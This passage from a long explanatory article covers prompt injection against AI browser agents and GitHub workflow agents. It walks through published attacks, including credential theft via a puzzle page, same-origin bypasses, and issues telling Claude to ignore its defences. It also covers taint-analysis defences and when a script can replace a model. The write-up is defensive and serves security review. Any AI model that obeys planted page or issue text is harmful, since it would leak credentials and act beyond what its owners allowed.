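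Google's scan suggests that criminals are still at an early stage. According to SecurityWeek, the findings included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search promotion and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. One page contained instructions for the agent to email a computer's password file and login keys. But in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google reports no significant amount of the more advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's figure of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

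### Agents inside a logged-in browser

Zscaler's test agent could lose only the money it held, but an agent built into someone's browser may be able to act on every site where that person is logged in.

Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with agents and found that some let the agent read across this boundary. In their attack, a malicious page embeds a second site in a frame and contains instructions for the agent to include the frame's contents in any summary. When the user requests a summary, the agent types it into a form that sends it to the attacker.

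They carried out the full attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, using test pages. The attack also requires the second site to allow other sites to embed it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox exposed less of the page to their agents, which limited what the agents could do.

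The security firm LayerX extracted credentials from six browser agents using text that anyone could read. It published the attack, which it calls BioShocking, shortly before July 2026. The attack begins when a user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The last step sends the agent to another address to copy a code, and that address redirects to the user's private GitHub repository. All six agents copied the login details there and entered them as the answer.

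LayerX had put the credentials there itself, so nobody lost anything. It reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. By its account, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch for its Chrome extension failed, Perplexity closed the report and the other three never replied. Removing hidden text wouldn't have helped, because the user had asked the agent to follow the puzzle's instructions. LayerX recommends asking the user for confirmation before the agent reads from a logged-in account, which would have interrupted the theft.

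In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome that attackers could exploit without putting instructions in a page. The extension starts a built-in task when the user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's site, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another browser extension with access to that site could forge it. The Hacker News inspected Claude for Chrome's code and confirmed the flaw, which had no patch as of 14 July.

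Anthropic had already limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks after an earlier attack, so the forged click couldn't supply new instructions. But three of the nine tasks read the user's email, documents or calendar. In the default mode the user had to approve the task, but in the "Act without asking" mode it ran silently. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups this with three other July disclosures as one shared flaw. That grouping misleads anyone who has to fix it, because Manifold's remedy is one line of ordinary code that rejects forged clicks, and no such line exists for BioShocking.

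Malicious extensions were still a problem in September, when Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that they could manipulate the agents in five browser products.

### A price monitor and a buying agent

Suppose someone wants to buy a coffee grinder if its price falls below £40. Its real price is £90, and the shop owner is dishonest. A script could fetch the product page every morning, read the price field, convert it to a number and send an email if the number is below 40. Alternatively, an agent with a browser and a saved card could check the price and buy the grinder.

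The shopkeeper can put £35 in the price field and still charge £90 at the checkout. The script reads only that field, so it accepts the false price. If the field is in the page's structured data, the shopkeeper can change it without altering what human visitors see. The agent may also accept the false price, but it might notice a second price elsewhere on the page, as Saxton's agents did.

The shopkeeper can also add hidden text telling buyers to pay a £3 registration fee on another site first. The script never reads this text. If the shopkeeper puts the sentence in the price field instead, the conversion to a number fails and the script stops with an error. The script has no code for paying a fee, so the sentence can't make it pay one unless the programmer mishandled the field, for example by pasting it into a shell command. The agent reads the sentence with the rest of the page. If it obeys,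 it can pay the fee, and a £40 spending limit won't stop it. It might also order ten grinders or open another site where its owner is logged in.

The script is less safe if its owner lets it buy the grinder automatically:

| What the shopkeeper does | Script that sends an email | Script that buys | Agent that buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false price | The owner gets a misleading email | It may pay £90 | It may pay £90, unless it notices |
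| Adds an instruction to the page | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | It may do anything its tools and logins allow |

The buying script can't take new instructions from the page, but it can still lose £90, and may lose another £90 the next morning if nobody wrote a rule against buying twice. The programmer can prevent both losses by making the script check the final total before paying and stop after one order. Putting the same checks around the agent would also help.

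Neither check helps if the shopkeeper really charges £35 but sends an empty box. With the script that only sends an email, the owner can still look up the shop before paying.

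## Tracing outside text to the actions it can cause

Developers can look for these attacks before an attacker does by following outside text through a workflow to every action it could influence. Security engineers call this taint analysis. A source is where outside text enters, a sink is where it can cause an effect, and a guard is a check that blocks the path between them. For the agent that buys a coffee grinder, the product page is a source, the payment is a sink, and a check of the final total is a guard. Developers list the sources and sinks, then check whether every path between them has a working guard.

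*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintAWI, a program that automates this method by reading workflow files and reporting unguarded paths. One person can also apply the method by hand to a single repository.

### Finding the model steps

A reviewer first needs to know which workflows call a model. Searching for vendors' packaged actions, such as Claude Code Action, now finds a smaller share of new agent workflows than it used to. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) traced the history of agent workflows across more than 196,000 repositories in *GHAgentCI*. In the second quarter of 2025, 73.9% of new agent workflows used a vendor's action, but by the third quarter of 2026 only 42.1% did. Nearly all the rest either ran an agent's command-line program from a shell step or used GitHub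 Agentic Workflows, a system that compiles a Markdown description into a workflow.

Even their broader search missed some agents. They checked 200 workflows that it hadn't flagged but that contained words such as "agent", and found that 11 called an agent.

An agent can also be inside another file that the workflow calls. *Agentic Actions Auditor*, an audit procedure that the security company Trail of Bits wrote for coding agents, includes opening these files, but only one level deep, so a person has to follow any further references.

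### Listing the sources

GitHub's *Script injections* lists event fields to distrust, whose names typically end in "body", "default_branch", "email", "head_ref", "label", "message", "name", "page_name", "ref" or "title". Outsiders can choose branch names, commit messages and email addresses as well as an issue's title and body. According to Lobacevski (2021) in *Keeping your GitHub Actions and workflows secure Part 2*, an outsider is unlikely to control the base repository's name, the hash of a change or the pull request number, so these values are much safer.

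File names are easy to overlook as a source of outside text. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, attacked a Datadog repository through a file name. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper explain in *When an AI agent came knocking* that a workflow listed the documentation files changed in a pull request and pasted the list into a shell script. The vulnerable steps were ordinary shell code. The attacker put a command in a file name, and the second attempt ran code and pushed a harmless commit to a new branch. Datadog's repository rules protected the main branch. Orca Security lists a same-day attack on a Microsoft repository through a branch name.

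Attackers can automate this kind of mapping too. According to StepSecurity, the account's README described an index of 47 vulnerability patterns used to scan repositories.

Several other sources don't appear as a named field in the workflow file:

- Serialised event data. A workflow can convert the whole event into one string and give that to a model. The word "title" never appears in the file, but the string contains the title and everything else the stranger wrote.
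- Tool results. An agent may start with only an issue number and fetch the text itself. Most agents receive the raw Markdown, including text that GitHub hides from human readers, according to *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026).
- Instruction files in a contributor's branch. Coding agents look in the repository for standing instructions, and a stranger can change those files in a pull request. *GitInject* (2026) identifies this as the central structural failure in the workflows it tested live.
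- Build output and error logs. A contributor can write a test that fails and prints any text they like. A workflow that asks a model to explain the failure then passes that text on.
- Memory. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a document it reads today can influence an unrelated task weeks later, as Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns.

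### Two ways to reach a sink

Wang and colleagues divide the dangerous paths into two patterns. In the prompt-to-agent pattern, outside text enters an agent's prompt and steers how it uses its tools, as happened in Khan's test of Cline's triage workflow. Wang and colleagues treat the prompt as the sink because the model chooses what happens after that point.

In the prompt-to-script pattern, outside text influences what a model writes, and a later script uses the output without checking it. The sink is the operation in that script, such as a command that edits an issue or pushes code, so the model doesn't need any tools.

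One of GitHub's own starter workflow templates followed this pattern. It asked a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary into a shell command between single quotation marks. If the summary contained a single quotation mark, the quoted text ended there and the shell could run whatever followed. An attacker therefore needed only to influence the wording of a summary, and a reviewer who checked only which tools the model had would have missed the flaw. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still used the old version.

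The list of sinks should therefore include each agent's tools and credentials, every command that uses a model's output, and the places where output becomes public. In several of the earlier attacks, the agent leaked credentials by writing them in a comment.

### The five rules

TaintAWI represents a workflow as a graph. The nodes are values and steps, and the arrows show where data can flow and which step can run next. Wang and colleagues use the following notation:

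- τ(v) is the taint state of node v. It is ⊤ if outside text may have influenced v, and ⊥ otherwise.
- u ⇝ v means that data can flow from u to v.
- Src is the set of sources.
- A is one call to a packaged action that uses a model. Prompt(A) is the set of its prompt inputs, and Output(A) is the set of its outputs.
- Agentic is the set of calls in which the model has tools.
- Snk is the set of sensitive operations in later steps.

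| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything an outsider can write is tainted. | u ∈ Src → τ(u) = ⊤ |
| 2 | Taint goes wherever the workflow carries the data. | τ(u) = ⊤, u ⇝ v → τ(v) = ⊤ |
| 3 | Tainted text in an agent's prompt is a prompt-to-agent path. | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), A ∈ Agentic → prompt-to-agent |
| 4 | If tainted text enters a model's prompt, all output of that call is tainted. | τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤ |
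| 5 | Tainted model output that reaches a sensitive operation is a prompt-to-script path. | τ(v) = ⊤, v ∈ Output(A), v ⇝ w, w ∈ Snk → prompt-to-script |

Rules 1 and 2 are ordinary taint analysis and work just as well without a model. Human reviewers often make mistakes with rule 2. Trail of Bits says the path they miss most often is one where a workflow copies an issue's body into an environment variable and mentions only the variable's name in the prompt. The prompt then appears to contain no outside text.

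Rule 4 carries taint from the model's input to its output. When Wang and colleagues switched the rule off, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they had confirmed, and no prompt-to-script paths.

### Why all the output counts as tainted

An analyst can read the code of ordinary software to see whether an input affects an output, but nobody can do that for a language model. A stranger's sentence might make a model answer "bug" when it would otherwise have answered "question", in which case the stranger has chosen the output even though it contains none of their words. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives this hidden influence as one reason traditional taint tracking doesn't transfer directly to agents.

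Treating all output as tainted avoids missing such cases, but it can produce false alarms. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 8,119 values that real Python programs insert into prompts and found that about 93% influenced the model's output. They then took 353 pairs of an inserted value and a dangerous operation in the same program. Flagging every pair caught all 110 real paths, but only 31.2% of the alarms were correct.

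That makes rule 4 look worse than it is. The test flagged every pair without checking whether the program ever passed the model's output to the dangerous operation. Since most values influenced the output, most of the false alarms probably came from skipping that check, which rule 5 includes.

Xu and colleagues also tried ignoring values that left no trace in the output and checking the remaining code separately. In their best configuration, 72.5% of alarms were correct and the method found 93.6% of the real paths. But they labelled the values using outputs from plausible, ordinary inputs, and an attacker's input wouldn't be ordinary. Human reviewers found a real path in 4 of the 30 pairs labelled "ignored".

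For a security review, it seems better to keep rule 4 and use the type of output to decide what to check first. The reviewers found a real path in 52 of 61 pairs where the model wrote code, but in only 4 of 26 where it picked a category.

### Deciding what counts as a guard

After applying the five rules, TaintAWI discards any path that a guard stops outsiders from using. Without this step, it would have reported 881 workflows rather than 519. All the guards Wang and colleagues list restrict who can start the model, through either a setting in the action or a condition in the workflow, such as requiring a maintainer to apply a label first. A setting that lets anyone start the model doesn't count as a guard. Reviewers should also record checks on the content, such as code that compares a model's answer with a fixed list.

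A reviewer has to check that each guard applies to the event that starts the workflow. Trail of Bits tells auditors to reject the excuse that a workflow runs only on maintainers' pull requests. The pull_request_target event gives a workflow access to the repository's secrets, and any outsider can trigger it by opening a pull request. Ogenrwot and colleagues found 327 agent workflows that used this event, and only 55% restricted who could start them.

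An instruction in the prompt to ignore injections is not a guard, because it works only if the model follows it, and the attacker is trying to mislead that same model.

Attackers can also tailor their text to counter such a warning. Hours after attacking Datadog's workflow through a file name, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where Claude sorted new reports. The issues told Claude to disregard specific defensive instructions in Datadog's prompt. Claude recognised both attacks and refused, so the prompt may well have helped. Hamsen and colleagues also found that even if Claude had obeyed, the attacker couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the repository. A reviewer needs to know what an attacker could do if Claude obeyed, because that doesn't depend on what the next issue contains.

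### The Codex issue labeller

OpenAI develops its Codex agent in a public repository, openai/codex, and uses Codex to label the issues there. Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of this workflow as their main example. OpenAI's workflow file, *Issue Labeler*, has two jobs. The first gives Codex the issue's title and body, a list of labels, and rules for choosing among them, and Codex returns its choices as structured data. The second adds those labels to the issue.

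Normally only people with write access to a repository can start the Codex action, according to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*. The labeller has to work on reports from the public, so its developers set the list of allowed users to everyone. That leaves both patterns open:

| Point in the workflow | What happens to the stranger's text | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Issue title and body | It enters the workflow. | 1 |
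| Codex's prompt | It joins OpenAI's instructions and may steer the agent. The prompt-to-agent path ends here. | 2 and 3 |
| Codex's final message | It may influence the labels that Codex returns. | 4 |
| Variable in the second job | The workflow carries the labels across. | 2 |
| Command that edits the issue | The script applies the labels. The prompt-to-script path ends here. | 5 |

OpenAI limited the possible damage on both paths. In the first job, the GitHub token can only read the repository's contents. By default, the Codex action also removes the agent's administrator rights and runs the agent in a sandbox without network access. The action sends requests through a proxy that holds the OpenAI API key, though OpenAI warns that Codex could read the key if it can access the memory of running processes.

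The second job has a token that can write to issues. Its script takes the issue number from GitHub rather than from Codex, so a stranger can't use the script to relabel someone else's issue. It also quotes the variables, which stops the shell from running their contents as commands. The script checks that Codex returned a list, but it never compares the labels with the ones in the prompt, and the required output format accepts any text as a label.

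A stranger may therefore be able to choose the labels on their own issue. This is usually a nuisance, but it becomes serious if another workflow treats one of those labels as a maintainer's approval.

Google made the opposite mistake in an example workflow for Gemini CLI. Its script checked the labels but took the issue number from the model's answer, so an attacker could use one issue to change the labels on another issue or pull request. Wang and colleagues found that more than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw, and OpenAI acknowledged their report about the labeller.

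Trail of Bits recommends writing each path as numbered steps, from the attacker's first action to a specific consequence. "A stranger chooses the labels on their own issue" is much more useful to a maintainer than "untrusted input reaches a prompt". Naming the consequence also makes it easy to distinguish the labeller from GitHub's old summary template, where untrusted input reaching a prompt could end with a stranger running commands.

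### How many workflows have open paths

Wang and colleagues first examined 1,033 actions that looked likely to use AI. Only 21 had settings to control who could start them. About 300 of the actions turned out not to use a language model, but even excluding those, fewer than 3% had such settings. Actions with these settings make up a much larger share of actual use. The ten most popular actions appeared 7,258 times in the workflows the team collected, and 5,704 of those uses were of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main actions, which both have the settings. A developer can still configure these actions to let anyone start them, as OpenAI did for its labeller.

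The researchers then ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It reported 519 potential vulnerabilities, and they confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and the other 153 had already been reported but not fixed.

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 419 contained prompt-to-script paths, 103 contained prompt-to-agent paths, and 26 contained both. Prompt-to-script paths were more common partly because developers had copied GitHub's old summary template, which used GitHub's ai-inference action. That action calls a model without giving it tools, and it accounts for 393 of the cases.

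"Confirmed" means the researchers reviewed the workflow by hand and judged that an outsider could exploit the path. They assumed an attacker who can post issues, pull requests and comments but can't change the workflow or its settings. They didn't measure how often each model would follow injected instructions. The count also includes the Codex labeller, where the likely harm is a wrong label. The count is therefore better evidence of how often developers leave paths open than of how many projects a stranger could take over.

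Maintainers' responses provided a small independent check on the findings. The researchers chose 187 of the previously unknown cases to disclose first, but 102 of these were in repositories with no private way to report a vulnerability. They received 26 responses, and in 24 cases the maintainers accepted the report or fixed the problem.

### What a workflow file doesn't show

The researchers also ran four existing scanners on the same workflows. Each found between 66 and 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, and none found any prompt-to-script paths, because they stop following the text once it reaches a prompt. The comparison favours TaintAWI, since all 496 cases came from its own reports. Still, a clean result from one of the other scanners isn't evidence that a workflow's scripts handle model output safely.

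The researchers looked for cases that TaintAWI had missed by reviewing 400 reports that only the other scanners had produced, and found 13 real vulnerabilities. That doesn't give an overall miss rate, because every tool may overlook the same path. TaintAWI can miss complicated shell code, scripts in separate files and commands that a program builds while it runs. The survey also covered only workflows that call a known AI action, so it would have left out many that start an agent from the command line.

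Text that an agent fetches is harder to trace. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue number and letting it retrieve the issue with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model tell them apart. But the text still reaches the model, and fetching the issue separately did little to protect the Claude Code Action workflows that Aikido tested.

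The change also removes the visible link between the issue and the prompt, so a tool that reads only the workflow file may find nothing to report. Trail of Bits tells auditors to look for commands in the prompt that fetch issues or pull requests, and to mark those fetches as happening only at run time. If the agent can choose what to fetch, the reviewer has to treat everything its tools can read as a possible source.

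## Deciding whether a step needs a model

Tracing outside text through a workflow shows which model steps a stranger can reach. A developer can guard those steps, but it's worth asking first whether each one needs a model. Many steps only copy a value, compare two values or post a prewritten comment, and ordinary code does this faster and at almost no cost. However, code can't interpret what a reporter meant, and how much that matters varies from step to step.

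### What a stranger can make a step do

A step's reachable actions are everything that some input could make it do, given its code, tools and permissions. Write A(s, x) for the set of actions that step s takes on input x, and X for the set of all inputs a stranger could submit. The reachable actions are then:

R(s) = ⋃ A(s, x), taken over every x in X

The stranger chooses x. Only someone who can change the code, the tools or the permissions can change R(s).

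A reviewer can work out R(s) for a scripted step by reading its code, because outside text can affect which of the actions in the code runs but can't add new ones. For example, a script that adds the label "windows" when the reporter picks Windows from a menu can only add the label or do nothing, even if the reporter fills the rest of the form with instructions.

Nobody can work out an agent's A(s, x) for every issue a stranger might write, so the reviewer has to assume that R(s) includes every call the tools accept and the permissions allow. If the agent has a shell, those calls include running any program the machine can run. Cline's maintainers never wrote a step that installed packages, but their triage agent could install one, and it did in Khan's tests.

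This reasoning holds only if the script treats outside text only as data. If a script pastes an issue title into a shell command, an attacker can use the title to make the script do anything the shell can do. But a programmer can fix that mistake, and the limit then holds for every input, including unanticipated ones.

### Repeatability is a separate property

A model can be deterministic, always producing the same output for the same input, and still be open to injection. Determinism alone therefore does not make a script safe, although people often give it as the reason.

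Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in September 2025, describes how to make a model give the same output each time it gets the same input. He asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

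The differences came from the server. It processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Rounding then makes the totals differ slightly, which is occasionally enough to change a token. He rewrote the operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary one.

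A model repaired in this way would follow a successful injection every time. That could help an attacker, who could test an input on a private copy of the workflow and know that it would work on the real one. By contrast, a script that assigns each new issue to a random member of a five-person team is unpredictable, but the most an attacker can do is get an issue assigned to one of those five people.

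The word "deterministic" is also confusing, because some authors apply it to systems that contain models. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* calls a system deterministic if it makes several model calls in a fixed order. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), about assigning customs codes to goods, uses the word for fixed stages in which a model does narrow tasks. A fixed order makes the data easier to trace, but outside text can still reach a model. A buyer who hears that a product is deterministic should ask whether any step calls a model and what that step can do.

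### One labeller, three designs

Suppose a repository has 12 labels and its maintainers want a workflow to label each new issue.

The first design uses keyword rules. For example, *auto-labeler*, an app available on GitHub, matches patterns against an issue's title and body. In its example configuration, the word "help" triggers the label "help wanted", so a report that the help page won't load would get a label meant for tasks that need volunteers. A scripted labeller needs very little access. The example workflow in GitHub's *Add labels to issues* has permission only to write to issues. That permission would also allow it to close or rewrite them, but the script has no code to do either.

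In the second design, a script sends the title and body to a model that has no tools and asks it to choose labels. The script holds the API key and never passes it to the model. Another script discards anything in the answer that isn't on the list of 12 labels and applies the rest to the issue whose number GitHub supplied.

The third design gives the issue to an agent with a shell and asks it to apply the labels. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, an injected agent with a shell can search configuration files, login keys, information about running processes, and workflow logs for credentials. It can then upload what it finds or hide it in a public comment.

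| | Keyword rules | Model without tools, answer checked | Agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an attacker gets a wrong label | Uses the keyword | Persuades the model | Persuades the model |
| Worst result of one issue | The wrong labels on that issue | The wrong labels on that issue | Anything the machine, credentials and network permit |
| What a reviewer has to check | One script | Two scripts and what enters the prompt | Every tool, credential and network route |

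Each of the 12 labels is either on or off, so the first two designs can produce at most 2¹² = 4,096 results for an issue, including no labels. GitHub Next's *Safe Outputs*, an early version of the documentation for GitHub's agent workflows, shows a configuration with a list of allowed labels and a maximum of three. That maximum reduces the number of possible results to 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299.

The safety of these designs depends on what the reachable actions can do, not on how many there are. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 124 labels per repository across 30 popular repositories. That allows more than 10³⁷ combinations, but each one is only a set of labels on an issue. A step with just two reachable actions is more dangerous if one of them publishes a release.

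An attacker can game the first two designs. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, an older guide to Google's practices, Zinkevich warns that people learn which signals a ranking system rewards and adjust their posts to match. Anyone can read keyword rules kept in a public repository, so an attacker doesn't have to guess them. The model may well be harder to fool.

Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers doesn't stop a stranger from influencing which one it gives. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested this with gpt-4o-mini classifying security logs as malicious or benign. Attackers added text that claimed to come from a security administrator. With a simple prompt, this made the model classify 68% of malicious entries as benign. The rate fell to 15% with a more structured prompt, but was 33% when the output was restricted to two permitted answers. The model is small and old, so these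 rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The weakness doesn't depend on the model, however, because the code checks only that "benign" is a permitted answer, not that it is correct.

A wrong label can also start other workflows. GitHub's *LabelOps* explains how to set this up, with an example in which adding the label "deploy" builds and publishes a preview of a pull request. A labeller with "deploy" on its list may therefore be able to cause a deployment. The reviewer has to count whatever other workflows do in response to a label among the labeller's reachable actions, and labels that start workflows are best left off the list.

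The protection comes from limiting actions, so the worst result is the same in both designs even though only the second contains a model. Leaving out the model is the simplest way to get that limit, because there is then no model output to check. In the second design, the developer has to keep tools and secrets away from the model, check every label, and make sure the model can't choose which issue to edit. Even experienced teams miss one of these steps. OpenAI's labeller for Codex didn't check the labels, and Google's example let the model supply the issue number.

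### Sorting the work field by field

A task rarely needs a model for every part. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a practical way to separate the parts. The team wanted to turn industrial workers' shift logs into structured summaries. Its prototype gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format, but none contained all the required sections.

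The team then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether the input already contained its value. The input contained timestamps, record numbers and the operator's severity ratings, but not the type of event or the follow-up tasks implied by a handover note. This took hours rather than days, and over half the fields needed no model. The team recorded the results in a registry that marks each field "deterministic" or "llm_required".

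In the new version, code copies the deterministic fields from the log. The model answers specific questions about the other fields, and each answer includes the number of the record it concerns. Code then builds each output record from the source and adds only the fields that the registry assigns to the model. If the model also returns a wrong value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.

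On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with all required sections rose from zero to 47%, then to 100% after the team handled shifts in which nothing had happened. The team wanted reliability rather than protection from attackers, but the design also helps with security. An instruction planted in a log entry can't change the timestamp or the severity, though it might change how the model classifies an event.

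The registry shouldn't also serve as a list of trusted fields. One of the copied fields is the free-text description, which may contain text written by an attacker. Copying the text exactly preserves any injection in it, so a model that is given the summary in a later step will read the injection too.

For an automation that reads public content, a developer can put these questions to each field or step, stopping at the first yes:

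1. Is the value already in the input? Copy it with code.
2. Can a short rule work it out, or could the reporter choose it from a menu? Write the rule or add the menu.
3. Does it require understanding free text, with an answer that code can check? Use a model without tools, and let code check the answer and act on it.
4. Does each thing to look at depend on what the last one revealed? Consider an agent, and restrict its tools, secrets and writes.

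Whether or not the step uses a model, the developer should then assume that an attacker controls the result. If the worst action that result could cause would be intolerable, a person should decide instead. The table applies the questions to issue triage.

| Step | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add "needs-triage" | Script | Every issue gets it |
| Record the operating system | Script | The reporter picks it from a menu |
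| Ask for a missing version number | Script | The field is empty, and the comment is prewritten |
| Tell a bug from a feature request | Model without tools | Reporters use their own words, but there are few possible answers |
| Find duplicates | Script, then model without tools | A search finds ten candidates, and the model picks one or none |
| Find the cause in the code | Agent | What one file contains determines which to open next |

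OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, first published in April 2025, suggests building an agent for work that involves nuanced judgement, rules that have become hard to maintain, or a lot of unstructured data. Otherwise, it advises, "a deterministic solution may suffice". These criteria are better at identifying work that needs a model than work that needs an agent. For example, telling a bug from a feature request involves judgement and unstructured text, but a single model call can do it. OpenAI's definition of an agent excludes single-turn models and simple classifiers, so the fourth question in the list is still necessary.

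The security organisation OWASP proposes a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. One way to apply it is to consider each step separately and decide whether it needs a model.

### Who controls the sequence

Even when several steps need a model, code can decide what happens next. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a system at the company Imprint with a "coordinator" setting, which is "llm" if a model chooses the tool calls or "script" if a Python program does.

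Larson added the second option after a small failure. Colleagues posted pull requests in a chat channel to ask for reviews, and he wanted finished ones marked as merged. He gave a model four instructions: read the last ten messages, extract the links, check each pull request on GitHub, and mark the merged or closed ones. It usually worked, but it sometimes marked a pull request that was still open, and then nobody reviewed it. None of the four instructions required judgement, so a script could follow them.

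The "script" setting doesn't by itself limit what a workflow can do. Larson's scripts have the same tools and permissions as the model, and a script can start a second agent with full access to them, so a reviewer has to look for such calls. Larson still builds every workflow with the model first and rewrites it only if it proves slow or unreliable. That seems fine for workflows that read messages from colleagues. But a workflow that reads posts by strangers could do damage before anyone rewrote it, so its first version should run on test data with no real credentials.

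NVIDIA's framework has four levels of autonomy. The last column of the table applies them to issue labelling.

| Level | NVIDIA's name | What decides the next step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inference API | Nothing to decide, as there is one model call | A model proposes labels |
| 1 | Deterministic system | Code, in a fixed order | One call summarises the issue and a second labels the summary |
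| 2 | Weakly autonomous system | The model, at fixed points | A model sends the issue to one of three specialised prompts |
| 3 | Fully autonomous system | The model, as often as it likes | An agent investigates and applies labels |

The keyword labeller doesn't belong in this table because even level 0 calls a model. The levels indicate how hard it is to trace untrusted data. At levels 1 and 2, a reviewer can list every path that data can take. At level 3, the model can loop, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps.

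A higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools, and says a fully autonomous system may be fairly low-risk if it has no sensitive tools and something validates its output. GitHub's old template for summarising issues was only level 0, because it made a single model call, but it could let a stranger run commands.

A program can also keep some control over open-ended work, such as searching code for security flaws. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes running such a task in a loop where the model chooses each step, while the program sets the maximum number of steps and decides when to stop. This limits how long an agent can work but not what it can do in one step, such as publishing a secret.

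### What scripting costs

The most obvious drawback of rules is that they miss some cases. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of extracting information from 5,680 invoices in many layouts, with errors from poor scanning. Fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 80.0%. (The paper calls this an 80-point gap, but it is about 60.) The patterns did worst on customer names and amounts of money, getting around 10% right. Someone could surely write better patterns, but they probably wouldn't close the gap.

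Trooskens and colleagues also tested a version in which code controlled the sequence and called the model only to extract fields. It matched the model's 80.0% on key fields and did better on individual invoice lines, at 80.4% against 74.5%. Letting code control the workflow did not reduce accuracy in this test, but removing the model altogether reduced it sharply.

Labelling looks similar. Johnston and colleagues used small open models without tools and reported that 89.84% of the labels were accurate. A larger model judged the labels, so the figure is less reliable than one from human reviewers. A fixed list of labels also has benefits beyond security. When one model could invent its own labels, it produced 8,020 different ones for 13,210 issues and used most of them only once.

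Scripts also break when their input changes. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that handles tens of thousands of faults a month in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault, and the system gradually replaces the model steps with rules. It removes the last model calls from a procedure only after at least 50 successful runs, 99% consistency in the model's classifications, a rule that covers every variation seen so far, and a person's review of the code. In eight months, fully scripted runs rose from none to about 45% of the total. About 30% still used a model for particular steps, and an agent ran the remaining 25%.

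One of the scripts failed when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system automatically switched that procedure back to a model, then restored the script after a series of clean runs. This is sensible for network equipment but risky for public content. If a script passes any input it can't parse to an agent, a stranger can reach the agent by writing something the script can't parse. The fallback should be a person, or a model whose actions are as limited as the script's.

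Rules can also accumulate until they are hard to change safely. Zinkevich recommends starting with simple rules but switching to machine learning before they get complicated, because "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable". *The First Rule of Machine Learning* gives the example of 195 handwritten rules that nobody can update without breaking something. Prompts can grow in the same way. Salesforce's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes one that grew with each failure until it resembled "software written in English", without making the agent noticeably more reliable.

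Zinkevich was writing about conventional machine learning, which remains an option. A small classifier trained on a project's old issues outputs a score for each label and doesn't follow instructions. An attacker can word an issue so that it gets the wrong label, much as with the keyword rules, but can't make the classifier do anything except label. But it needs a good supply of correctly labelled issues, which many projects lack.

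A model can reduce the work of writing scripts if it writes them before any outside text arrives. In another test by Trooskens and colleagues, a model wrote code for 400 structured tasks, and the code then ran without the model. Generating the code used 9,600 tokens, while calling the model directly used 552 per transaction, so the code used fewer tokens in total after about 17 transactions. The code for 16 tasks gave wrong answers, which testing caught before deployment. Larson finds that Claude Code can almost always turn his prompts into working scripts on the first attempt. Someone still has to review the generated code for security flaws.

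Rules can't do some work. In code review, scripts can run the tests, check the formatting and search for known dangerous functions, but they can't judge whether a change does what its author claims or whether the design makes sense. A model without tools can read the changed lines and write a comment, though code can't check that comment against a list of acceptable answers. An attacker may be able to make the model praise a bad change. If the model has no access to secrets and nothing merges code based on its comment, that is about the worst that can happen, and a maintainer who reads the change can catch it.

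### The case for keeping the agent

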